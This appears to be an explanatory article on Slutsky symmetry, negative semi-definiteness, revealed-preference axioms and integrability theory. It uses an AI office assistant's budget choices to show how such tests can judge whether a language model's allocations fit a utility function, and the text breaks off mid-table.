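# Slutsky symmetry and negative semi-definiteness as tests of whether an AI system's choices fit a utility function

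## What does the test ask, and what is a Slutsky matrix?

The Slutsky conditions are two mathematical requirements from consumer theory, the branch of economics that studies how a buyer with limited money chooses among goods at given prices. They concern how purchases respond to price changes, and economists use them to judge whether a buyer's choices could come from pursuing a single fixed goal. The conditions can also be applied to a language model. Suppose a model receives a sum of money and a list of prices, divides the sum among malaria nets, school meals and wells, and then does so again many times at different prices. The conditions are used to judge whether one fixed ranking of all the possible combinations could explain every answer. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes budget questions of this kind for evaluating language models, in which the model divides groceries,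 a retirement portfolio or working time. The test needs no answer key, because it compares the model's responses only with each other.

Researchers have practical reasons to ask whether an AI system's choices fit a utility function. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, point out that a lack of stable preferences could expose a system to Dutch-booking, in which an adversary offers a set of bets that together guarantee the system a loss. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, are concerned with trust, since people have little reason to rely on a system if they cannot tell from its choice in one situation what it will choose in a related one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that anyone who lets a model allocate money also gives authority to the preferences behind its choices. Consistency does not guarantee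 good conduct, because a system can pursue a terrible objective consistently, and philosophers dispute how much a utility function reveals about the agent it describes.

### Bundles, budgets and demand

Suppose an office gives an AI assistant 120 dollars to order coffee at 2 dollars a cup and sandwiches at 3 dollars each. If the assistant orders 30 coffees and 20 sandwiches, its bundle x is the list of quantities (30, 20). The list of prices is p = (2, 3), the spending money is w = 120, and together they make up the budget (p, w). A bundle is affordable if its total cost is at most w. Economists write that cost as p·x, the sum of each quantity times its price, which here is 2 × 30 + 3 × 20 = 120.

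This set-up assumes that every unit of a good costs the same, so there are no bulk discounts, and that the buyer can order any quantity, including fractions such as half a sandwich. It assumes very little about what the goods are. In *Consumer Theory*, Levin and Milgrom (2004) leave that to whoever builds the model, and their examples range from tickets to particular World Series games to broad categories such as food and shelter. The goods could equally be malaria nets and wells.

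The assistant would usually order something else at other prices or with more money. Its demand function x(p, w) gives its order for every combination of prices p and budget w. Suppose the assistant always spends half its money on each good. Then it buys x_1 = w/(2p_1) coffees and x_2 = w/(2p_2) sandwiches, which at the prices above is 30 coffees and 20 sandwiches.

A utility representation is a function u that assigns a number to every bundle so that each order the assistant places has the highest number among the bundles it could afford. For the half-and-half rule, u can be the number of coffees multiplied by the number of sandwiches. The actual order scores 30 × 20 = 600, while (36, 16) and (24, 24), which also cost 120 dollars, both score 576. Doubling all the scores would represent the same choices, because only their ranking matters. The representation can hold even if the assistant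 never calculates the product or feels any desire for coffee. Eugen Slutsky, the economist and statistician for whom the conditions are named, wanted an economics independent of psychological claims. In his 1915 paper *On the Theory of the Budget of the Consumer*, he therefore defined the more useful of two combinations as the one an individual moves to when free to choose between them.

The test uses two further properties of demand. The first is budget exhaustion, also known as Walras's law, which requires the bundle to cost exactly w. An assistant that stops at 110 dollars when a few more coffees would have been welcome violates it. The property follows if, for every bundle, there is another bundle close by that the buyer likes better. Without an assumption of this sort, any orders would fit a utility function that gives every bundle the same score, since all affordable bundles would tie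 for first place. The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 12* rules out such flat preferences for this reason.

The other is homogeneity, which means that multiplying all prices and the budget by the same number leaves demand unchanged. If the office restates its prices and budget in cents (200, 300 and 12,000), its order should stay the same, because it can afford the same bundles as before.

### Two effects of a price change

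If the price of coffee rises from 2 dollars to 3, the assistant has two reasons to change its order. Coffee is now more expensive relative to sandwiches, and the 120-dollar budget buys less. To separate the two, suppose the office raises the budget just enough to cover the old order. At the new prices, 30 coffees and 20 sandwiches cost 150 dollars, so the office adds 30 dollars.

| Situation | Coffee price | Sandwich price | Budget | Coffees | Sandwiches |
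|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 3 | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| Dearer coffee, larger budget | 3 | 3 | 150 | 25 | 25 |
| Dearer coffee, same budget | 3 | 3 | 120 | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the assistant could repeat its old order, but it buys five fewer coffees and five more sandwiches. This is the substitution effect, the part of the response that comes from relative prices alone. When the extra 30 dollars is taken away, the assistant buys five fewer of each, which is the income effect. Together, the two effects reduce coffee by ten but cancel out for sandwiches, so someone who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that the price of coffee doesn't affect how many sandwiches the assistant buys.

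The middle row shows what Slutsky called a compensated price change. In his example, bread becomes more expensive and wages rise just enough for workers to buy the same quantities as before. He argued that they would still buy less bread. His paper drew little notice at first, and John Hicks and R.G.D. Allen rediscovered the result 19 years later, as the Minneapolis Fed's *The Mechanics of Demand* recounts.

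### The matrix

The Slutsky matrix, S, collects these compensated responses for every pair of goods, using very small price changes in place of a whole dollar. With L goods it has L rows and L columns. The entry in row i and column j is

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j · ∂x_i/∂w

The first term, ∂x_i/∂p_j, is the rate at which purchases of good i change as the price of good j rises while the budget stays fixed. The second term adds the effect of compensating the buyer for the price rise. Its first factor, x_j, is the quantity of good j in the current bundle, which is also the rate at which the budget must grow with the price to keep that bundle affordable. For example, a buyer of 30 coffees needs 30 cents more for each cent added to the price of a coffee. The other factor, ∂x_i/∂w, is the amount of good i that the buyer adds per extra dollar of budget. Both terms come from the demand function, so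 an observer can compute S without knowing a utility function.

At the original prices the assistant's raw response of coffee to its own price is −15 cups per dollar. An extra dollar of budget buys a quarter of a coffee, and the compensation runs at 30 dollars per dollar of price increase, so S_11 = −15 + 30 × 0.25 = −7.5. (The table showed a fall of only five because the response weakens over the course of a full dollar. A rise of one cent, with compensation, cuts the order by about 0.075 cups, in line with the formula.) For the effect of the sandwich price on coffee the raw response is zero, the bundle contains 20 sandwiches, and S_12 = 0 + 20 × 0.25 = 5. The full matrix is:

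| | Price of coffee | Price of sandwiches |
|---|---|---|
| Coffees | −7.5 | 5 |
| Sandwiches | 5 | −3.33 |

Symmetry requires that S_ij = S_ji for every pair of goods, so entries mirrored across the table's diagonal are equal. A compensated rise in the price of sandwiches must change coffee purchases at the same rate as a compensated rise in the price of coffee changes sandwich purchases. Both rates are 5 here. Slutsky called this the law of reversibility and thought it especially desirable to check it empirically. Levin and Milgrom call symmetry the most surprising part of the result. In their example, the compensated response of butter purchases, in kilograms, to the price of a compact disk equals the compensated response of disk purchases to the price of a kilogram of butter.

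Negative semi-definiteness concerns several prices moving at once. Let v be a list of price changes, one for each good. Multiplying the matrix S by v gives the compensated change in every quantity, and v'Sv multiplies each of those changes by the matching price change and adds the results. S is negative semi-definite if v'Sv ≤ 0 for every v, which means that compensated purchases never move in the same direction as prices on balance. Suppose coffee's price rises and sandwiches' price falls at the same rate, so v = (1, −1). Coffee purchases then change at a rate of −12.5 and sandwich purchases at +8.33, so v'Sv = 1 × (−12.5) + (−1) × 8.33, or about −20.8. If only one price moves, the condition reduces to S_ii ≤ 0, which is Slutsky's point about bread. The "semi" allows for zero, which occurs when all prices rise in the same proportion and the budget keeps pace, because homogeneity implies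 that purchases then stay the same.

A differentiable demand function that satisfies homogeneity and budget exhaustion comes from maximising a utility function if and only if its Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semi-definite. Kono (2025) starts from this result in *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry*. With only two goods, however, the symmetry condition adds nothing to the test, because homogeneity and budget exhaustion already make a two-by-two Slutsky matrix symmetric, as Oyama (2025) shows in *Consumer Choice*. The two fives in the office example therefore had to match. A budget experiment needs at least three goods to test symmetry separately from those two properties.

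### Contradictions between separate choices

A more direct way to catch an inconsistent buyer is to look for choices that clash. Suppose the assistant orders (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), spending 10 dollars each time. At the first prices, (2, 4) would have cost only 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 dollars, so the assistant passed over a bundle it could easily afford. At the second prices it passed over (4, 2), which would also have cost 8 dollars. These choices clash because no single ranking can put each bundle strictly above the other. The example comes from the University of Wisconsin notes.

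The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, excludes such pairs. If a buyer takes bundle x when a different bundle y is affordable, the buyer never takes y when x is affordable. Paul Samuelson introduced the axiom in 1938, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the development from his axiom to current tests on language models.

Checking pairs is not enough. A second example from the Wisconsin notes has three goods, and the buyer takes one unit of a single good each time. The three bundles are A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1).

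| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1, 1) | B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1.5) | C | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The buyer took A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable and cheaper. No two rows contradict each other, so the data satisfy WARP. For example, the buyer could not afford A when they took B. But no ranking fits the data, because it would have to place A at least as high as B, B at least as high as C, and C strictly above A.

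The generalised axiom of revealed preference, GARP, closes this gap. It rules out loops of any length in which the buyer chooses each bundle when the next one is affordable, chooses the last when the first is affordable, and at least once passes over a bundle that cost strictly less than the buyer spent. Oyama gives a loop of three choices, each from a budget of 8, in which the bundle passed over always costs exactly 8. Those choices satisfy GARP, since a buyer who liked all three bundles equally could have made them. They would violate the strong axiom, an earlier axiom from 1950 that assumes a single best bundle in every budget. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous and increasing utility function could have produced it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the many extensions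 of that result.

WARP and GARP apply to a plain list of prices and purchases, so they require no guess about what the buyer would have done at other prices. A Slutsky matrix consists of slopes that describe how demand changes near a given budget. Computing one requires a smooth demand function that is either known or well estimated. The matrix shows the size of each response and the pair of goods involved, whereas a GARP violation shows only a loop of inconsistent choices.

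The two approaches are nonetheless closely related. In the clash between (4, 2) and (2, 4), moving from the second order to the first raises the price of coffee by 1 and lowers the price of sandwiches by 1, yet the assistant buys two more coffees and two fewer sandwiches. Price changes times quantity changes add up to 4, and negative semi-definiteness rules out a positive sum for small compensated changes. Border (2016), in *WARP and the Slutsky matrix*, proves in general that if a differentiable demand function exhausts the budget and satisfies WARP everywhere, its Slutsky matrix is negative semi-definite. With three or more goods, WARP does not imply symmetry. Aguiar and Serrano (2018), in *Classifying bounded rationality in limited data sets*, build on the connection by relating violations of the matrix properties to the length of the loops in a buyer's choices.

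## Why do the two conditions amount to having a utility function?

If a buyer maximises a utility function, a little calculus shows that its demand function satisfies Slutsky symmetry and negative semi-definiteness. Proving the converse means constructing a utility function for a demand function that meets both conditions. This is much harder, and economists had no general proof until 1971.

### From a utility function to the matrix

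The easy half is shorter if we look for the smallest budget that reaches a given level of utility, instead of the best bundle that a given budget can buy. This smallest budget is the expenditure function e(p, u), the lowest cost at prices p of any bundle whose utility is at least u. For the assistant that spends half its money on coffee and half on sandwiches, with utility equal to coffees times sandwiches, the expenditure function is e(p, u) = 2√(p_1 p_2 u). At prices of 2 and 3 dollars, a utility of 600 costs 2√3600 = 120 dollars, the same budget with which the assistant reached it.

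The slopes of this function are quantities of goods. Let x be the cheapest bundle that reaches level u at prices p. If prices change to q, the buyer can still reach u by keeping x, at a cost of q·x, so e(q, u) is never more than q·x. The gap q·x − e(q, u) is therefore zero at q = p and nowhere negative. A smooth function has zero slope at its lowest point, which means that

∂e/∂p_i = x_i

If someone buys 30 coffees, a one-cent rise in the price of coffee adds 30 cents to the cost of staying at the same level of utility, because switching to sandwiches saves a negligible amount when the price change is so small. This is an example of Shephard's lemma.

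The cheapest bundle that reaches u is also the bundle the buyer would order with a budget of e(p, u), so the lemma can be rewritten with the demand function on the right, as ∂e/∂p_i = x_i(p, e(p, u)). Now differentiate both sides with respect to the price of good j. That price affects the right-hand side directly and also through the budget e, whose own slope is x_j:

∂²e/∂p_i∂p_j = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j · ∂x_i/∂w = S_ij

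The Slutsky matrix is thus the matrix of second derivatives of the expenditure function. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter, so S_ij = S_ji. This alone explains the odd equality between butter and compact disks. As a check, the second derivatives of 2√(p_1 p_2 u) at prices 2 and 3 and utility 600 are −7.5, 5 and −3.33, matching the entries in the assistant's matrix.

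Negative semi-definiteness follows from the inequality used for Shephard's lemma. If the buyer kept the same bundle x, its cost q·x would be linear in the prices q. Substituting one good for another can only save money, so e lies on or below that line and touches it at the current prices. A function that lies on or below its tangent at every point is concave, so its second-derivative matrix is negative semi-definite.

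Slutsky's compensated price change leaves the assistant just enough money to buy its old bundle, whereas the expenditure function gives the least money it needs to reach its old level of utility. When coffee rises from 2 dollars to 3, the assistant needs 150 dollars to buy its old order but only about 147 to reach its old utility. For a rise of one cent, the two budgets are 120.30 and 120.2996 dollars. The difference shrinks with the square of the price change, so it does not affect the slopes that make up S.

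### From the matrix back to a utility function

In the other direction the observer knows only the demand function x(p, w). But if a utility function lay behind it, the expenditure function would have to satisfy

∂e/∂p_i = x_i(p, e) for every good i

and the right-hand side is observable. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, sets out the resulting plan, which is to solve these equations for e and then read the utility function off the solution. The word integrability refers to this step, since solving differential equations means integrating them.

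A solution starts from some budget w_0 at prices p_0. As prices change, the budget changes continuously, rising by x_i cents for each cent added to the price of good i. If a utility function exists, the resulting budget e(p) leaves the buyer exactly as well off at prices p as at the start. This procedure always works when only one price varies. When several vary, different routes between the same two sets of prices may lead to different budgets.

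Suppose the price of good i rises by a small amount a and the price of good j by a small amount b. If the price of good i rises first, the budget must grow by about a·x_i to compensate. This compensated rise changes the quantity of good j to x_j + a·S_ji, so when the price of good j rises, the budget must grow by b times that new quantity. The total increase is a·x_i + b·x_j + ab·S_ji, leaving aside terms in a² and b² that are the same in either order. If the price of good j rises first, the last term is ab·S_ij instead. The two orders lead to the same budget only if S_ij = S_ji.

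A demand function from an exercise by Oyama shows the mismatch. A buyer divides a budget among three goods, and each good's share is the price of the next good in the cycle divided by P, the sum of the three prices. The shares are therefore p_2/P for good 1, p_3/P for good 2 and p_1/P for good 3. The buyer spends the whole budget, and the demand function satisfies homogeneity. With 90 dollars at prices (1, 1, 1), the buyer takes 30 units of each good, and the matrix entries are S_12 = 30 and S_21 = 0.

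Solving the equations along two routes to prices (2, 2, 1) gives the following budgets:

| Route | Start | After the first doubling | After the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 doubles, then good 2 | 90 | 110.23 | 128.92 |
| Good 2 doubles, then good 1 | 90 | 110.23 | 150.79 |

No expenditure function can fit this buyer, because it would have to take two values at the same prices. More generally, Frobenius's theorem shows that if the demand function is continuously differentiable, the system has a unique solution for every starting budget, at least for nearby prices, if and only if S is symmetric everywhere.

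Suppose S is symmetric and the solutions extend to all prices. Border shows that two different solutions never cross, because only one solution passes through each point. Any two starting budgets (p, w) therefore lie either on the same solution or on two solutions, one of which is higher at all prices. This ordering ranks the bundles. The score of the bundle x(p, w) is the height of the solution through (p, w) at any fixed reference prices p*. This is the budget that would leave the buyer equally well off at prices p*.

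It remains to show that the buyer's choice has the highest score among the bundles it could afford, and for this the proof needs negative semi-definiteness. Since S is the second-derivative matrix of each solution, the condition makes every solution concave, as an expenditure function must be. The effect on choices appears if prices move in a straight line from p_0 to p_0 + d while the budget follows the solution through the starting point. After a fraction t of the journey, the bundle is changing at the rate Sd. At the current prices, p_0 + td, this change has no net cost, because a buyer that exhausts a compensated budget swaps goods of equal value. So (p_0 + td)'Sd = 0, and the cost of the bundle at the original prices changes at the rate

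p_0'Sd = −t · d'Sd ≥ 0

So at the original prices, no bundle on the solution costs less than the one the buyer originally chose. Bundles on higher solutions cost more. After further work to rule out ties, Border concludes that the original choice was the best affordable one.

*The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) gives an example of what can happen without negative semi-definiteness. A buyer of two goods values each good in proportion to the quantity of it already in the bundle, and stops trading when these relative values match relative prices. At prices (1, 1) and a budget of 2, the buyer stops at (1, 1). The equations have a solution here, a score that ranks bundles by x_1² + x_2². But (1, 1) scores 2, while (1.5, 0.5), which costs the same, scores 2.5. The buyer has stopped at the lowest-scoring bundle on the budget line. Symmetry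 guarantees a score whose slopes match prices at the chosen bundle, but slopes can match prices at a minimum along the budget line as well as at a maximum.

### Recovering one utility function

The method is easiest to follow with a Cobb–Douglas demand function, where the consumer spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. Border integrates one with two goods, where α is the share spent on good 1. Because demand is homogeneous, we can divide all prices and the budget by the price of good 2. Good 2 then costs 1, and the only price that can vary is p, the price of good 1. Demand is then x_1 = αw/p and x_2 = (1 − α)w, where w is the rescaled budget.

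The only equation left to solve is de/dp = αe/p. Dividing by e and integrating gives ln e = α ln p plus a constant, so e = K·p^α for some constant K. The solution that passes through a budget of w_0 at price p_0 has K = w_0/p_0^α. At a reference price of 1, the solution equals K, so the bundle bought at (p, w) receives the score w/p^α.

This is a score for budgets, and a utility function has to score bundles. The demand function can be inverted to find the budget at which the buyer chooses a given bundle: w = x_2/(1 − α) and p = αx_2/((1 − α)x_1). Substituting these into w/p^α yields

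u(x_1, x_2) = (x_1/α)^α · (x_2/(1 − α))^(1−α)

For the half-and-half assistant, α is 1/2 and the formula becomes 2√(x_1 x_2), which ranks bundles the same way as the product of coffees and sandwiches. Its order of 30 coffees and 20 sandwiches has a product of 600 and scores about 49. If coffees and sandwiches both cost 1, the assistant would spend a budget of 49 on about 24.5 of each, which also gives a product of about 600.

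Nobody has to guess the form of the utility function in advance. Border also applies the same steps to a linear demand function, in which purchases of good 1 fall steadily as its price rises and do not depend on the budget. If x_1 = 10 − 5p, the steps give u = x_2 − (10 − x_1)²/10. This result applies only at prices and budgets where both quantities are positive.

### The theorem of 1971

Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa proved the general result. In Border's statement, their theorem makes five assumptions about the demand function:

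1. The bundle costs exactly w at every combination of positive prices and budget.
2. The demand for each good is differentiable everywhere.
3. The Slutsky matrix is symmetric everywhere.
4. The Slutsky matrix is negative semi-definite everywhere.
5. As long as prices stay between two fixed positive bounds, the response of each good to an extra dollar, ∂x_i/∂w, also stays within a finite bound, however large or small the budget.

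Under these assumptions, there is a utility function on the set of bundles that the buyer purchases at some budget, and x(p, w) is always the single best affordable bundle in that set. The theorem does not define a utility for bundles that the buyer would never purchase.

The fifth assumption is a technical one that prevents two solutions from branching out of one starting budget, which is needed because the ranking depends on solutions that never meet. Homogeneity is not on the list because the other assumptions imply it. Budget exhaustion gives p'S = 0, as in the argument about swapping goods of equal value. If S is symmetric, then Sp = 0 as well, so demand does not change when all prices and the budget rise in the same proportion. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) weakens the differentiability assumption and extends the theorem to demand functions with kinks.

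The problem was studied long before it was solved. According to Hosoya's 2024 paper, Giovanni Antonelli wrote the first monograph on it in 1886. Antonelli worked with the prices at which a buyer would hold a given bundle, rather than the bundle bought at given prices, and already had a version of the symmetry condition. Vilfredo Pareto took up the question in 1906. After the mathematician Vito Volterra criticised his treatment, Pareto tried to build a theory of the consumer without the symmetry condition, which he argued had to do with the order in which people consume goods. *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian Theorem* credits Slutsky with proving in 1915 that any demand function that comes from utility maximisation must meet the integrability conditions.

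Samuelson connected the two versions in 1950 by showing that Antonelli's matrix is the inverse of a part of Slutsky's, so if one is symmetric, the other is too. Hurwicz and Uzawa added a proof that works directly from the demand function and covers all positive prices. Frobenius's theorem alone guarantees a solution only in some neighbourhood of the starting prices, which is not enough to rank bundles that the buyer purchases at very different prices.

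### What each condition contributes

Negative semi-definiteness corresponds closely to WARP, the rule that no two choices contradict each other. In one direction the proof is short. Suppose the buyer chooses x_0 at prices p_0. Prices then change to p_1, the budget changes so that x_0 is still just affordable, and the buyer picks a different bundle x_1. Since x_0 was available for the second choice, WARP requires that x_1 was too expensive for the first, so p_0·x_1 > p_0·x_0. At the new prices both bundles cost the same, p_1·x_1 = p_1·x_0. Subtracting the inequality from the equation gives

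(p_1 − p_0)·(x_1 − x_0) < 0

so quantities move against prices on balance. For a small price change tv, the change in the bundle is approximately tSv, and the product is approximately t²·v'Sv. Dividing by t² and letting t shrink to zero leaves v'Sv ≤ 0. Border attributes the argument to Samuelson, and its modern form to a 1976 paper by Richard Kihlstrom, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein.

The strict inequality became a weak one in the last step, and the converse fails for that reason. As Mas-Colell, Sonnenschein and Kihlstrom (1976), in *The Demand Theory of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, established, some demand functions violate WARP even though their matrix is negative semi-definite. A negative definite matrix, for which v'Sv is strictly below zero, does imply WARP, though WARP does not require it. (The strict inequality applies only to price changes that alter relative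 prices.)

The gap can be closed by either weakening the axiom or adding symmetry. *Slutsky Matrix Norms and the Size of Bounded Rationality* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2014) uses a weaker version that allows exact ties. Under this version, if the buyer chooses bundle A when bundle B is affordable, then A must cost at least the whole budget when the buyer chooses B. For a smooth demand function that exhausts the budget, this holds if and only if S is negative semi-definite and Sp = 0. With symmetry added, the full WARP follows. Hurwicz and Uzawa derive it from their assumptions in proving the 1971 theorem, so a demand function that passes both Slutsky tests and meets the technical conditions must satisfy it.

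Symmetry rules out a kind of inconsistency that may not show up in any comparison of two choices. For example, the buyer with the cyclic spending rule starts with 90 dollars at prices (1, 1, 1). The price of good 1 doubles, then the price of good 2 doubles, then good 1 returns to its old price, and finally good 2 does too. Throughout, the buyer's budget changes by exactly enough to compensate for the price changes. It goes from 90 dollars to 110.23, 128.92, 94.24 and finally 76.95. Prices are back where they started, but the buyer has about 13 dollars less.

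That shortfall leaves room to pay the buyer slightly more than the compensation at every moment and still end at 90 dollars. Economists call such a round trip a Ville cycle, after Jean Ville, who described it in 1946. Throughout the cycle, the budget grows faster, or shrinks more slowly, than the cost of the current bundle. A buyer with a utility function would become steadily better off, which is impossible because the cycle ends with the same prices and budget as it began. Samuelson described a buyer who can be led through such a cycle as "easily cheated". Hurwicz and Marcel Richter proved in 1979, as Aguiar and Serrano report, that a smooth demand function has no Ville cycles exactly when its Slutsky matrix is symmetric.

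A Ville cycle is a continuous counterpart of the loops that GARP forbids. For separate choices, Mas-Colell and colleagues show that negative semi-definiteness and symmetry together are equivalent to the strong axiom, which excludes contradictory loops of every length. Neither condition implies the other. In 1960, David Gale constructed a three-good demand function that satisfies WARP but violates the strong axiom, so it must fail symmetry. Hosoya's buyer with the sum-of-squares score satisfies symmetry but violates WARP. With a budget of 5 at prices (2, 1) and again at (1, 2), this buyer repeats the assistant's clash between (4, 2) and (2, 4) at half the scale.

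Hosoya also separates the two conditions' roles in a model of how a buyer arrives at a choice. The buyer does not know its whole ranking, only which small trades look like improvements on its present bundle, and it keeps making such trades within its budget. Hosoya proves that, whatever rule it uses to pick among improving trades, the buyer settles on the bundle its demand function prescribes if and only if both conditions hold in the form suited to his model. If symmetry fails, some sequences of improving trades return to the bundle they started from. If symmetry holds but negative semi-definiteness fails, improving trades can lead away from the prescribed bundle, as they do from (1, 1) in the sum-of-squares example.

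### Why symmetry needs three goods

The rule that a two-good matrix is always symmetric follows from two equations. Budget exhaustion gives p'S = 0, whose first component is

p_1·S_11 + p_2·S_21 = 0

Homogeneity gives Sp = 0, whose first component is

p_1·S_11 + p_2·S_12 = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p_2(S_21 − S_12) = 0, and since prices are positive, the two entries are equal. In the office example, both equations are 2 × (−7.5) + 3 × 5 = 0. If a two-good experiment finds asymmetry, the cause must be a failure of budget exhaustion or homogeneity, or an error in measuring the slopes. Gunsilius and Sithole (2026), in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, note that an influential method for measuring consumer welfare covers only two goods and so does not require a symmetry check. Hugh Rose proved the corresponding result for separate choices in 1958, showing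 that with two goods, any data that satisfy WARP also satisfy the strong axiom.

With more goods, the same two equations make some of the symmetry conditions redundant. A matrix for L goods has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of mirrored entries, but once the entries for the first L − 1 goods are known, Sp = 0 determines the last column and p'S = 0 determines the last row. If the smaller matrix for those L − 1 goods is symmetric, the full one is too. Symmetry therefore imposes (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 independent restrictions at each budget, one for each pair of mirrored entries in the smaller matrix. Kono works with this smaller matrix from the start by expressing all prices relative to that of one good.

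| Goods | Pairs of mirrored entries | Independent symmetry restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 |

With three goods, checking one pair of entries is enough to test symmetry. The ratios (S_12 − S_21)/p_3, (S_23 − S_32)/p_1 and (S_31 − S_13)/p_2 must be equal, so either all three pairs match or none does. For the cyclic buyer at prices (1, 1, 1), the difference in each pair is 30, so the matrix is not symmetric. It is still negative semi-definite at this budget, because v'Sv is −15 times the sum of the squared differences between the three price changes. A test of negative semi-definiteness alone would therefore not detect the violation there.

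An experiment can test symmetry only if prices vary in enough directions, however many goods it includes. If the prices of malaria nets and wells always rise and fall together, a buyer's spending on the two behaves like spending on one good. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, shows that when prices and budgets vary continuously, negative semi-definiteness entails symmetry if and only if all the price lists, each divided by its budget, lie in a common two-dimensional plane. For a finite experiment, the paper gives a condition on every group of three budgets. Some weighted average of two of the price lists, again divided by their budgets, must be at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good. If every group of three meets this condition, WARP and the strong axiom agree on any choices the buyer could make. An experimenter can check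 this before collecting any answers, and should choose prices and budgets so that at least one group fails the condition.

Where symmetry has content, it is much harder to satisfy than negative semi-definiteness. Hosoya shows that, for three or more goods, the buyers who satisfy his version of symmetry form a nowhere dense set, so an arbitrarily small change can make a buyer violate it. Negative semi-definiteness is an inequality, so a buyer who satisfies it by some margin still satisfies it after a small change. Kono concludes that a test of both conditions should detect irrational demand much more often than a test of negative semi-definiteness alone. Small estimation errors can also break symmetry, so a matrix estimated from imperfect data will almost never be exactly symmetric, even if the buyer has a utility function.

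## What does breaking each condition reveal?

A demand function that exhausts its budget can still fail symmetry, homogeneity or negative semi-definiteness. *Slutsky matrix norms* (Aguiar and Serrano, 2017) links failures of symmetry to inattention to changes in purchasing power, failures of homogeneity to money illusion, and failures of negative semi-definiteness to violations of the compensated law of demand (the rule that compensated purchases do not move in the same direction as prices). These labels describe patterns in the choices but do not identify the kind of buyer who made them, because very different buyers can produce the same asymmetric matrix.

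### A buyer that fails only symmetry

Suppose the office adds juice to its order, so that good 1 is coffee, good 2 is sandwiches and good 3 is juice. Aguiar and Serrano (2022), in *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry*, give a demand function that would suit such an assistant:

x_1 = w(p_1 + (1 − c)p_2) / (2p_1(p_1 + p_2))

x_2 = w(p_1 + (1 − c)p_2) / (2p_2(p_1 + p_2))

x_3 = wcp_2 / (p_3(p_1 + p_2))

Here c is a fixed number, zero or greater. Under these formulas, the assistant spends the fraction c·p_2/(p_1 + p_2) of its budget on juice and divides the rest equally between coffee and sandwiches. It therefore spends more on juice when sandwiches become more expensive relative to coffee, and less when coffee becomes more expensive relative to sandwiches. The rule satisfies budget exhaustion and homogeneity.

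With c = 0.5, a budget of 100 dollars and every price at 1 dollar, a quarter of the money goes on juice and the bundle is (37.5, 37.5, 25). The Slutsky matrix at that budget is:

| | Price of coffee | Price of sandwiches | Price of juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffees | −17.19 | 7.81 | 9.38 |
| Sandwiches | 20.31 | −29.69 | 9.38 |
| Juices | −3.13 | 21.88 | −18.75 |

A compensated rise of one cent in the price of sandwiches adds about 0.08 coffees to the order, while the same rise in the price of coffee adds about 0.20 sandwiches. A compensated rise in the price of juice leads the assistant to buy more coffee, but a rise in the price of coffee leads it to buy less juice. The gap between the two cross-price effects is the same size for all three pairs of goods, 12.5 units per dollar, as it must be with three goods at equal prices.

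Negative semi-definiteness still holds. Only the average of each mirrored pair affects v'Sv, and for this matrix

v'Sv = −14.06(v_1 − v_2)² − 3.13(v_1 − v_3)² − 15.63(v_2 − v_3)²

which is never positive.

Which conditions fail depends on c. At c = 0 the assistant never buys juice and follows the half-and-half rule, so both conditions hold. For any c above 0, symmetry fails. As long as the formulas give positive quantities, negative semi-definiteness holds at a given budget exactly when (1 − cr)² ≥ cr(1 − r)², where r = p_2/(p_1 + p_2). This inequality holds at all prices if c is 1 or less, although Aguiar and Serrano say that negative semi-definiteness fails from c = 1 upward. Above 1 it fails at some prices, and when all three prices are equal it fails once c passes about 1.22. At c = 1.5 the entry for coffee's response to its own price is +7.8, so the assistant buys more coffee when its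 price rises and the budget is adjusted to compensate. This contradicts Slutsky's claim about bread, and two choices are enough to show it.

### Compensation that depends on the route

Samuelson and later textbook writers found symmetry hard to explain in economic terms. Aguiar and Serrano's 2022 paper gives an equivalent condition on behaviour, called symmetric attention to compensated price-paths. This condition requires that the money needed to compensate a buyer for a set of price changes not depend on the order of the changes.

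The office can make two price changes in either order. Change A raises the price of coffee by 10 cents and lowers the price of sandwiches by 10 cents. Change B raises the price of coffee by 10 cents and lowers the price of juice by 15 cents. Either change alone leaves the cost of the original order at exactly 100 dollars, so whichever comes first needs no compensation. The assistant then adjusts its order, and the office changes the budget so that the assistant can just afford the adjusted order after the second change. The table compares the assistant with a buyer who starts from the same order but always spends 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent of the budget on the three goods. Because these shares are fixed, the buyer has a utility function.

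| Order of the changes | Final budget, fixed shares | Final budget, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 99.66 | 100.15 |
| B, then A | 99.66 | 99.65 |

Both rows end at the same prices. The fixed-share buyer also ends with the same budget in both, but the assistant's budget differs by 49 cents. For small changes, the gap is approximately q'(S' − S)r, where S' is S with its rows and columns swapped, and here q and r are the price lists after A alone and after B alone. The formula gives 50 cents.

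In *A New Look at the Symmetry of the Slutsky Matrix*, Aguiar and Serrano (2025) present the published version of this condition as a return to Slutsky's own motivation, and contrast it with the older characterisation by Ville cycles. Their condition uses only compensated price changes, whereas in a Ville cycle the budget change always more than compensates for the price change.

The office assistant has such a cycle. Suppose its budget follows exact compensation while the price of sandwiches gradually doubles, the price of coffee gradually doubles, and then each returns to 1 dollar in the same order:

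| Stage | Prices | Budget |
|---|---|---|
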